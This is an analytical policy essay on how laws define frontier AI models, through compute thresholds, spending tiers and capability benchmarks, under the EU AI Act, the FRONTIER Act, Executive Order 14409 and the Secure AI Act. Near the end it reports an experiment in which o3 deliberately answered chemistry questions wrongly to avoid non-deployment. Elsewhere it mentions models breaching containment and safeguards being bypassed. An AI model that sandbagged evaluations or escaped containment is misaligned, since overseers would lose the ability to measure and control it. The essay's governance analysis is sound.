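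A developer can merge several trained models, for instance by averaging their weights, with almost no new computation. Since the Act counts cumulative compute, the natural total for a merged model is the compute used to train all the models that went into it. If only the merging step counted, developers could easily avoid the threshold by merging models.

A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European businesses only adapt existing models and should not bear all the obligations for a small change. Airbnb, whose status under SB 53 is unclear because it adapts Alibaba's Qwen models, would almost certainly fall outside the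 EU rules for model providers.

The one-third rule has two weaknesses. The guidelines acknowledge that the modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. More seriously, Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions have quickly changed an open model's capabilities with a modest data set and far less than a third of the compute. Removing a model's safeguards is also a small modification. The Commission could still act in such cases, because the formal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but it would first have to learn of the modification.

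### What a narrow count leaves out

How much compute a developer reports depends heavily on which activities it is allowed to leave out. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sorts omissions by the excuse a developer could give. The developer could leave out operations that were not theoretically needed, such as multiplications by zero that the chips performed anyway. It could leave out work outside the final model's own training, such as building the data set or training a teacher model. It could also leave out abandoned branches, for example by training five versions and counting only the best.

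Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of developing DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 had learned from. DeepSeek was not trying to avoid regulation, but a law that counted costs the same way would give companies a reason to shift work into activities it left out.

Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, with two exceptions. The first is work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data, so that taking precautions doesn't bring a company closer to the threshold. Developers would have to give an auditable justification for this exception, because they could otherwise label ordinary training as safety work.

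The second exception, for open resources that a developer gets free from others, creates its own loophole. A company could train a base model with 9 × 10^24 operations, publish the weights, and then continue training with another 5 × 10^24. The total would be 1.4 × 10^25, but only the second part would count. The paper therefore suggests including anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

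The industry's Frontier Model Forum had recommended a narrower count of compute that leaves out discarded branches and repeated calculations. Its practical concern is reasonable, since research on one model feeds into the next and no company can divide it cleanly between them. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear, and rely on itemized reports that an auditor can check. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because training data written by people is expensive but takes no compute. In the EU, training cost is only one of the indicators the Commission may consider when it designates a model.

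### A capable model under the line

Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

Suppose a model falls 10 percent short of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply, but is still very good because its developer used better algorithms and carefully chosen data. Unless the developer volunteers that the model matches the best in the world, only designation can bring the model under the heavier duties.

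The rules on which compute counts can decide whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold. If the developer also spent 1.5 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning and synthetic data, the cumulative total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission would need the developer's training records to detect this, because an estimate from parameters and tokens alone would still give 9 × 10^24.

### The first months of enforcement

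The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

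The news service MLex reported in mid-2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the intervening year. The plan had little effect because the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 1, 2026, two months before the year ended.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. The office must therefore already have been sorting providers into two groups.

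The public can see little of how the Commission decides which models pose systemic risk. The Commission's announcement of its new powers doesn't give the number of notifications, successful rebuttals or designations. Article 52 requires a public list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The announcement links to guidelines, codes of practice and complaint tools, but not to such a list. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, updated in November, and the panel's latest meeting report mention no qualified alert. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether any company has rebutted the presumption or whether the Commission has ever designated a model below the threshold.

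The panel also held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping their developers' control, and then contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Both companies are obvious frontier developers, so we can learn about enforcement from these requests, but very little about the coverage test.

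The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. France and Germany had pressed the Commission a year earlier to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. An internal note made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026 but postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported. By April, tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, but the Commission had still not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*), although it has the legal power to do so quickly.

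That order of priorities looks backwards. A higher threshold would spare trailing models, but the Commission would also have to rely on designation to cover more capable ones, and designation depends on the criteria it put off.

### Who has a reason to correct the error

Unlike SB 53, the EU design can correct a compute threshold both when it covers a company by mistake and when it misses a dangerous model, but the two corrections are unlikely to work equally well. A company covered by mistake has the evidence and a motive to present it, although it must tell a regulator that its product is not among the best, which may be commercially awkward. When the threshold misses a dangerous model, the company has the same evidence but a strong incentive to withhold it.

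The Commission then has to suspect something before it can use its powers. Benchmarks help if the model is publicly available, but a developer's data, compute and internal test results are harder to check. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and calls for the capacity to verify compute use and evaluation results. Even well-known companies can surprise the regulator. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

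The AI Office is also short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Designation is labor-intensive because each case needs its own assessment and has to withstand a challenge in court.

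Regulating model by model adds work, because each new model can bring another notification and another set of arguments. The guidelines reduce this burden by treating a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Still, much of what makes a developer safe or dangerous lies in company-wide practices, such as how it guards its weights or contains its experiments. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want to regulate developers or families of models rather than individual models.

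The Act clearly covers established leaders, since their main models far exceed 10^25 operations. Its coverage of their unreleased models is less certain, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A regulator can reasonably treat an internal version as an early stage of a product, but would find it harder to include a model that the company never intends to sell.

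Whether the Act covers Safe Superintelligence depends on the same exclusion. The Act has no revenue test, so the lab would have the full duties as soon as it put a model above the threshold on the EU market, even if it had no sales. That is much better than California's delay of up to a year. But if the lab only uses its model internally, it has a strong argument that it has no duties under the Act, whereas SB 53 at least puts it in the lighter tier.

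The lower threshold is the main improvement for a low-cost follower such as Moonshot AI. A model with 50 billion active parameters crosses 10^25 operations at about 33 trillion tokens, a tenth of the tokens needed to cross California's threshold. If the follower stays just below 10^25, the Commission can still designate its model, but doing so is awkward. A model some months behind the best does not "match or exceed" them, so the Commission would probably have to rely on equivalent impact. Annex XIII measures reach partly by registered users, which leaves out people who download open weights and run them on their own machines.

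Amazon's retail revenue is irrelevant under the EU AI Act. If Amazon trains a model above the threshold, it must notify the Commission, and it may then argue that the model is well behind the leaders. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how strictly the Commission reads "exceptionally". A strict reading would keep Amazon under supervision while it tries to catch up, while a generous one would exempt the model from supervision but require the Commission to assess the next one again.

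## The FRONTIER Act: spending on AI development

A law that regulates individual models has to define where one model ends and the next begins, and which operations belong to each. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose avoiding this problem by regulating companies instead. Their approach would cover developers based on how much they spend on AI, and the duties could extend to everything a developer does with its models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, adopts part of this idea. It sorts developers into tiers by their AI spending over three years, but keeps a compute threshold and a revenue test.

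### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from risks that do not belong to any single model, which rules that cover each model separately would miss. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. An insider might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge.

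The same difficulty arises when a developer uses a powerful model internally, for example to trade quietly on financial markets. The danger then depends partly on the model and partly on the staff, strategies and other software around it. The Hugging Face attack fits the argument well, because the failure was in how OpenAI contained its experimental models.

They also complain that training compute had already become a poor guide to a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it reasoned at length before answering. Developers have since learned to run many small models in parallel on one task. A company could train twenty specialized models with 8 × 10^25 operations each, or 1.6 × 10^27 in total, without any of them reaching California's threshold.

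American law treats industries differently according to where the risk arises. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can quickly become risky if its procedures fail, so much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole and is stricter for larger banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a widely used model needs constant monitoring for new attacks.

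Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models, and that legislators without technical training can understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods. A high threshold also exempts startups. In 2025 they counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

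### Evasion, cheap followers and wasted money

A company could divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that courts and regulators already combine related companies in banking, bankruptcy and labor law, and that with so few firms near the frontier, any such maneuver would be conspicuous. This response is convincing when a company simply splits its spending, but less so when an independent partner pays for the data center where a lab trains its models.

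They take under-inclusion more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the leaders, a spending threshold will miss many of the relevant companies. They reply that the leaders would still create risks of their own, so a law aimed at the leaders would remain necessary even if it were no longer enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

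Spending is also a less direct measure of capability than compute. A bidding war for researchers raises every lab's costs without improving any model, and a wasteful company looks more advanced than a frugal one. Competition authorities use research spending as evidence of a firm's ability to innovate, but they consider it alongside other evidence, which a fixed threshold does not allow.

### Three tiers

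Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* puts the draft's threshold for a large frontier developer at more than $500 million in revenue, the figure California uses. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the frontier-safety part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with a new test. The table is based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

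| Tier | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use, by default every three months |
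| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such expenditures over 36 months | Retain a federally licensed organization that assesses, at least every six months, whether the company's safety measures are adequate |

A large developer's outside auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. A very large developer's outside assessor also judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are adequate. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended the bill's design as a way to tie coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" and leave startups alone.

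The spending threshold of $1 billion over 36 months averages about $333 million a year, a third of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute. The bill also requires each developer's totals to be recalculated on the first day of every month, which removes most of California's delay. The lab in the earlier example launches its first product in January 2027 and earns $3 billion by December. If it had already spent $1 billion on AI and the act were fully in force, it would become a large developer on February 1 and owe a framework 90 days later, in early May. California would wait until January 2028.

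The lowest tier is also stronger than California's. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce can also suspend the developer's model, including internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Act still uses compute to determine which developers it covers, so the company with twenty models just below the threshold would have no obligations, however much it spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a hybrid of this kind could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would have some of the faults of a model-based test. In the lowest tier, for example, a developer must publish a report for each "new" or substantially modified model, so the Commerce Department would have to write rules on what counts as a substantial modification. A company-based law could instead require disclosures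 at regular intervals and whenever a developer makes a decision that is likely to add major capabilities.

### Three developers and their tiers

Suppose a lab has spent $4 billion in three years, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and sold nothing. It has spent four times the amount required for the large tier, but the bill also requires revenue, so the lab stays in the lowest tier. It must report incidents and publish a report if it releases the model. It does not have to write a framework, hire an auditor, register, or tell the government what risks it sees in using the model internally. Safe Superintelligence could be in this position.

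Commentators disagree about how much of this problem the bill solved. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, considers it fixed and calls it the "Ilya loophole", after Safe Superintelligence's co-founder. The bill removed the June draft's revenue floor from the lowest tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, thinks a loophole remains, because a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and still not count as very large. Both descriptions are accurate, but King's point matters more, because the duties through which a government learns how a secretive lab protects its weights and uses its own models all begin in the large tier.

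The bill does not define "gross revenues." If the term includes interest, the test might accidentally cover labs it would otherwise miss. A lab that kept $1 billion in the bank at 4 percent interest would earn about $120 million in 36 months, more than twice the revenue threshold. Lawyers could argue for years about whether interest counts, and Congress should not let a lab's status depend on the answer.

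Suppose a firm reproduces a strong model for $300 million, partly by distilling a leader's model. If it did this three times in 36 months, it would spend only $900 million and stay out of the large tier, even if it earned $2 billion from the results. If it trained each model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would not be a frontier developer either, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded this under-inclusion, and the compute threshold makes it worse.

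The count could be even lower for a foreign firm such as Moonshot AI. The bill counts only amounts paid or incurred "in interstate or foreign commerce", which in American law means commerce among the states or between the United States and other countries. Salaries that a Beijing company pays engineers in Beijing arguably do not count.

The opposite error can happen at a big company with a mediocre model. Imagine a retailer that spends $400 million on a chat model, trains it with slightly more than 10^26 operations and ends up far behind the leaders. Over the same three years it spends $9.8 billion on product recommendations, delivery robots and fraud detection. Its AI spending totals $10.2 billion, and with more than $5 billion in sales it becomes a very large frontier developer, with the same duties as OpenAI. If only the chat model counted, the retailer would be in the lowest tier.

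The bill produces this result because it counts spending on any kind of artificial intelligence. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute counted only work on broadly trained models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, and Congress could fix the problem by adopting the same limit. Amazon would probably still qualify as large based on its spending on general-purpose models, which is reasonable for a company that could catch up to the frontier. For a company like Airbnb, the spending test is a clear improvement on California's revenue test. Even if regulators decided that adapting a big open model made Airbnb a frontier developer, its travel revenue would not put it in the large tier unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI.

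### What counts as spending

The bill counts amounts attributable to "artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", whether the company records them as an immediate expense or as an investment to write off over several years. This prevents a developer from shrinking its total by spreading the price of its chips over their working life.

It also makes the total change abruptly. If a company pays $1.5 billion for training chips in March 2027, the whole sum counts at once and drops out of the window 36 months later, even if the chips are still running. The company could then leave the large tier without reducing its training, if its other spending were low enough.

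Equipment costs are harder to attribute when a company uses the same equipment for AI development and other work. Running finished models for customers is not on the bill's list, but the same chips may train a model at night and run one for customers during the day. Suppose a cloud company builds a $6 billion data center and uses a quarter of the chip-hours for its own research and training, while the rest go to running models for customers and renting capacity to other businesses. Splitting the cost by chip-hours gives $1.5 billion of AI development spending, enough for the large tier. But the company could argue that it would have built the center for its customers anyway, so only the extra electricity and staff for training count, which might come to less than $200 million.

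The definition does not require that the AI be the company's own. Read literally, it treats a cloud provider's spending on chips that its customers use for training as attributable to AI training, so the provider's construction costs and a customer's rent could both count. This double counting would not matter in most cases, because a provider that has never trained a frontier model is outside the law. But it could lift a provider with one weak model of its own into the top tier.

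Spending on security and evaluation also counts toward the threshold, although Casper and colleagues had recommended excluding safety work. A developer that had already spent $980 million would therefore cross the threshold by paying $25 million for outside safety tests. The effect is probably small at this scale, and counting everything means regulators don't have to decide which work was really about safety.

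Accountants routinely handle such questions when they allocate shared costs, but they need a rule, and the bill has none. The rulemaking powers it lists cover frameworks, assessors, modifications, reporting procedures and the level of the thresholds, but none expressly covers how to calculate spending. Developers also don't have to report the figure. In the registration statement, a company gives its name, addresses, owners and contacts, and only companies that already consider themselves large have to file one. A developer that puts its own spending at $990 million does not have to show anyone how it reached that figure.

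### Affiliates

Like California's law, the bill adds up the figures of a developer and its affiliates, which answers the objection that companies could split their spending. But its definition of an affiliate leaves out direct control, which such definitions normally cover. It includes only an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled by another through one, or shares a controlling owner through one.

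Read literally, the definition of "affiliate" might exclude a parent company that owns a lab's shares directly. A lab with no sales could then stay in the lowest tier even though its parent earned billions. This is almost certainly a drafting error, and a court might read the definition more sensibly, but a company facing an annual audit has good reason to try the literal reading first.

The bill would not count spending by an outside investor that does not control the lab. If the investor gives the lab cash and the lab uses it to buy computing power, the purchase is the lab's own spending. If the investor instead lets the lab use its data center, the lab may have paid nothing that the bill would count.

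### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill creates a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The official may raise them by regulation but may not lower them.

This is hard to reconcile with the standard that the Under Secretary has to apply. The thresholds are supposed to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out others, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms each year halved the compute needed to train a dangerous model, one that took 10^26 operations when the law passed would take 2.5 × 10^25 at the first two-year review. The Under Secretary could find that the law was missing dangerous models and have no power to include them.

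LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common arrangement in which Congress writes a basic definition and an agency keeps a more detailed one up to date. Under the FRONTIER Act, the agency could narrow the law's reach, but only Congress could expand it. A reasonable argument for this one-way rule is that it would protect small developers from a regulator that wanted to extend its authority. The rule works fairly well for the dollar thresholds, since inflation and rising chip budgets will push more companies over them, but it does not work well for the compute threshold. King and the Canary Institute both want the official to be able to lower the compute threshold, and King would also let a model qualify through its benchmark results.

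The official in this post may struggle to review anything. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the only basis for the office is one line in the bill's definitions, with no authorized budget and no special power to hire experts. The June draft gave similar work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing office in the Commerce Department, and authorized $100 million a year for it through 2029. The Canary Institute adds that the bill grants no power to subpoena or demand documents after an incident. Without staff or records, the official would find it hard to dispute a company's account of how it divided the cost of a data center.

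### What critics want changed

King would classify a developer as very large if it crossed either the revenue or the spending threshold. That would cover the lab with no sales, but it would also repeat California's mistake of including companies with high revenue and relatively low AI spending. A travel company with $6 billion in revenue and $150 million in AI spending would enter the top tier after training one model above 10^26 operations. Using only the spending threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute does, would avoid both errors. The sponsors may have kept the revenue threshold to protect nonprofit research projects, but few of those spend $1 billion in three years, and the Act could exempt them by name.

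Other critics focus on the bill's effect on state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* explains that states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, and cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such duties. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that this ban would start at once and never expire, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. Carson also questions whether companies should decide if a risky model's benefits justify its release. The group also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no protected channel, a problem the June draft had at least partly addressed by banning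 retaliation.

Carson's statement does not discuss the spending test, but the ban on state rules makes that test more important. A state can now fix a gap in its definition by amending it. Under the bill, it could not require a framework audit from the $300 million follower or the lab without revenue. The ban might also remove duties that some companies have now. King reads it as applying to new state laws, whereas the Canary Institute expects it to displace the three existing ones. If the institute is right, a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years would no longer be required to have a safety framework.

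The bill has moved slowly since its introduction on July 23, 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a cosponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, pushed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. On September 9, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral there and to the science committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

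## Executive Order 14409 and the Secure AI Act: defining the frontier by capability

Training compute, revenue and spending are indirect evidence of what a model can do. Two federal measures from the summer of 2026 instead cover models based on their abilities. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, created a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release. The Secure AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, would require developers to give the government access for such tests. Neither specifies the score at which a model would be covered.

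### A classified threshold

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves officials to define "covered frontier model". It directs several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to choose a threshold. According to Defense One (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold after consulting other offices.

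A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two sides choose those partners together.

Only cyber capabilities count under the order, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. This is because the order is mainly meant to protect computer networks. Bommasani and colleagues recommended matching a law's metric to its aim in this way.

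Officials finished the framework for the scheme in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to people briefed on the framework, it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. In September another source described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

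Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. This doesn't justify hiding the general criteria, which the order does not classify. A White House official replied that the government need not share unclassified material with everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. A developer that was not invited cannot tell whether its model qualifies.

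The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework in September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of covered models as an unanswered question.

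### Releases held up in June

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models from all users. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, the controls were partially lifted on June 26, and Fable, the public version of Mythos, was released on June 30.

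At the government's request, OpenAI also limited access to its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners in late June. On July 7 it announced a public launch for July 9. The agencies had until August 1 to set the order's threshold, so neither company could have used it to predict how the government would treat its model.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. SmarterX identifies the writer as Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan and co-wrote the proposal for company-based regulation. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argues that delay is expensive because a lab has only a few months to earn good margins on a model before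 competitors catch up.

The government denies that it approves releases. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios in a statement, adding that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". This accurately describes the order, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls on Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. That argument is persuasive, since OpenAI agreed to the limited launch while saying publicly that it had wanted an open one.

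### The Secure AI Act

Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines a frontier model as a model, or a system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" on tasks that could seriously endanger national security, the country's economic security, or people's health or safety. The definition has no minimum for compute, revenue or spending.

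Much of this wording comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Biden order, as quoted by LawAI, applied to models that "could be easily modified" to perform well at such tasks. The models also had to be trained on broad data and have at least tens of billions of parameters. Warner's version drops both requirements and the word "easily".

The changes extend the definition to small, specialized models, such as one trained only on biological data. They also make it much harder to tell which models the definition covers. With enough money and data, someone could turn almost any decent open-weight model into a dangerous one, so the bill needs to specify how much modification counts.

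Some language about modification is still necessary. Officials reportedly imposed the June export controls after learning that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use the models' hacking abilities. A test of the models with those safeguards working would have missed the problem.

The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Its members would be officials from five parts of government and outside experts, some from AI companies. The board would develop evaluations to determine what counts as a high level of performance, and reassess them periodically.

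| Subject | Executive Order 14409 | Secure AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant abilities | Cyber capabilities | Any that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| Who sets the standard | Government officials, in secret | A board that includes outside experts and may close some sessions |
| Government access | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Mandatory, at least 21 days before release, and including the weights |
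| Government approval | Not required | Not required |
| Penalty for refusing access | None | At least $100,000 a day while the model is available |

The bill sets no deadline for the board's evaluations and does not delay the duty to provide access, so a developer that released a model soon after enactment would have to decide for itself what "high levels of performance" meant. It could contest having to list its model in a public registry, but NIST would still have to write the procedure for doing so. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) advises companies to prepare to document their coverage decisions, although the law firm considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form this session.

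### How scores become a scale

The executive order and the Act both rely on benchmarks. To run one, a tester gives a model a fixed set of tasks, marks each result by the same rules, and usually reports the percentage of successes. A cyber benchmark might contain 200 programs with known flaws. A model that broke into 130 of them would score 65 percent, and a regulator would then have to decide whether a model with that score was dangerous.

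A single benchmark distinguishes models only over a limited range. If the tasks are too easy, every good model scores close to 100 percent, and if they are too hard, every model scores close to zero. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks to get around this. Its statistical model estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using roughly this relationship:

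expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here e is about 2.718, and s describes how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and an s of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 would be expected to score 27 percent, one at 160 would score 50 percent, and one at 174 would score 80 percent. On an easier benchmark with the same s and a difficulty of 120, the two stronger models would score 98 and 99.5 percent, so that test would barely separate them.

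Epoch estimates all the model abilities and test difficulties together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that enough other models link those tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

In November 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the gap in time is:

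(174 − 169) / 14 ≈ 0.36 years, or a little over four months

A law could use this scale to cover every model within 14 points of the best, which is about a year's progress. With the best model at 174, the threshold would be 160. This would turn the one-year definition used by Brundage and colleagues into something a regulator could calculate. Classifying models near the threshold would still be imprecise, because each index value is an estimate and a difference of one or two points may mean nothing.

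### Fixed scores and moving thresholds

A fixed score can become obsolete within two years. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in a paper of the same name in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2 with tools.

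If Congress had set a threshold of 40 percent in early 2025, no model would have met it at first. By November, Moonshot AI was reporting 44.9 percent with tools for its open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, so the rule would have covered a low-cost follower. As with compute, the growing list of covered developers would be correct only if the threshold corresponded to a real danger, and nobody has shown that a given score on an academic exam does.

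A relative threshold doesn't expire in this way, but it isn't tied to danger either. Because the rule covers any model within 14 points of the best one, it would always cover at least one model, even if every model were harmless. Like any moving definition, it would also drop models that were still dangerous. For example, a model that scores 166 and can carry out serious cyberattacks would fall outside the rule once the best model passed 180, which would take about five months at the usual rate.

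A new release by one company could also immediately change another company's legal status. When the record rose from 169 to 174, a 14-point rule would have raised its threshold from 155 to 160, ending the duties that applied to a model at 157.

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 contained a third option. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. This would have kept the capability standard fixed while better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach it. According to LawAI, the legislature later replaced this test with the $100 million cost floor after objections that the bill would stifle innovation. The performance test was a better idea than the cost floor, although it measured general performance and would have needed new benchmarks as the old ones became too easy.

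### Why scores can mislead

If a benchmark's questions appear in its training data, a model can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. This is partly why SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair, lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Scores could therefore overstate or understate a model's skill.

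Developers usually want high scores on capability tests because customers notice them. If a high score led to an audit or a delayed launch, developers would have a reason to want lower scores. A developer could lower its score by submitting a version of its model that refuses many tasks, or by making little effort to get good results from the model.

A model may also underperform on purpose. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 found a document saying that a model would not be deployed if it scored too high in chemistry. The model then deliberately got some answers wrong. The experiment shows that a threshold can affect a model's score if the model learns about it, but not how often this happens in ordinary tests, because the researchers designed the situation to provoke such behavior. The *International AI Safety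 Report 2026* reports that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

Honest testers can also get very different results from the same model. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored about 25 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and about 39 percent with internet access and the ability to run code. A 30 percent threshold would have covered the model only when it was tested with tools. A law therefore needs to specify the tools, the instructions and the time or money a tester may spend on each task. Warner's bill helps by including systems made of several models, but it leaves the other testing details to the board.

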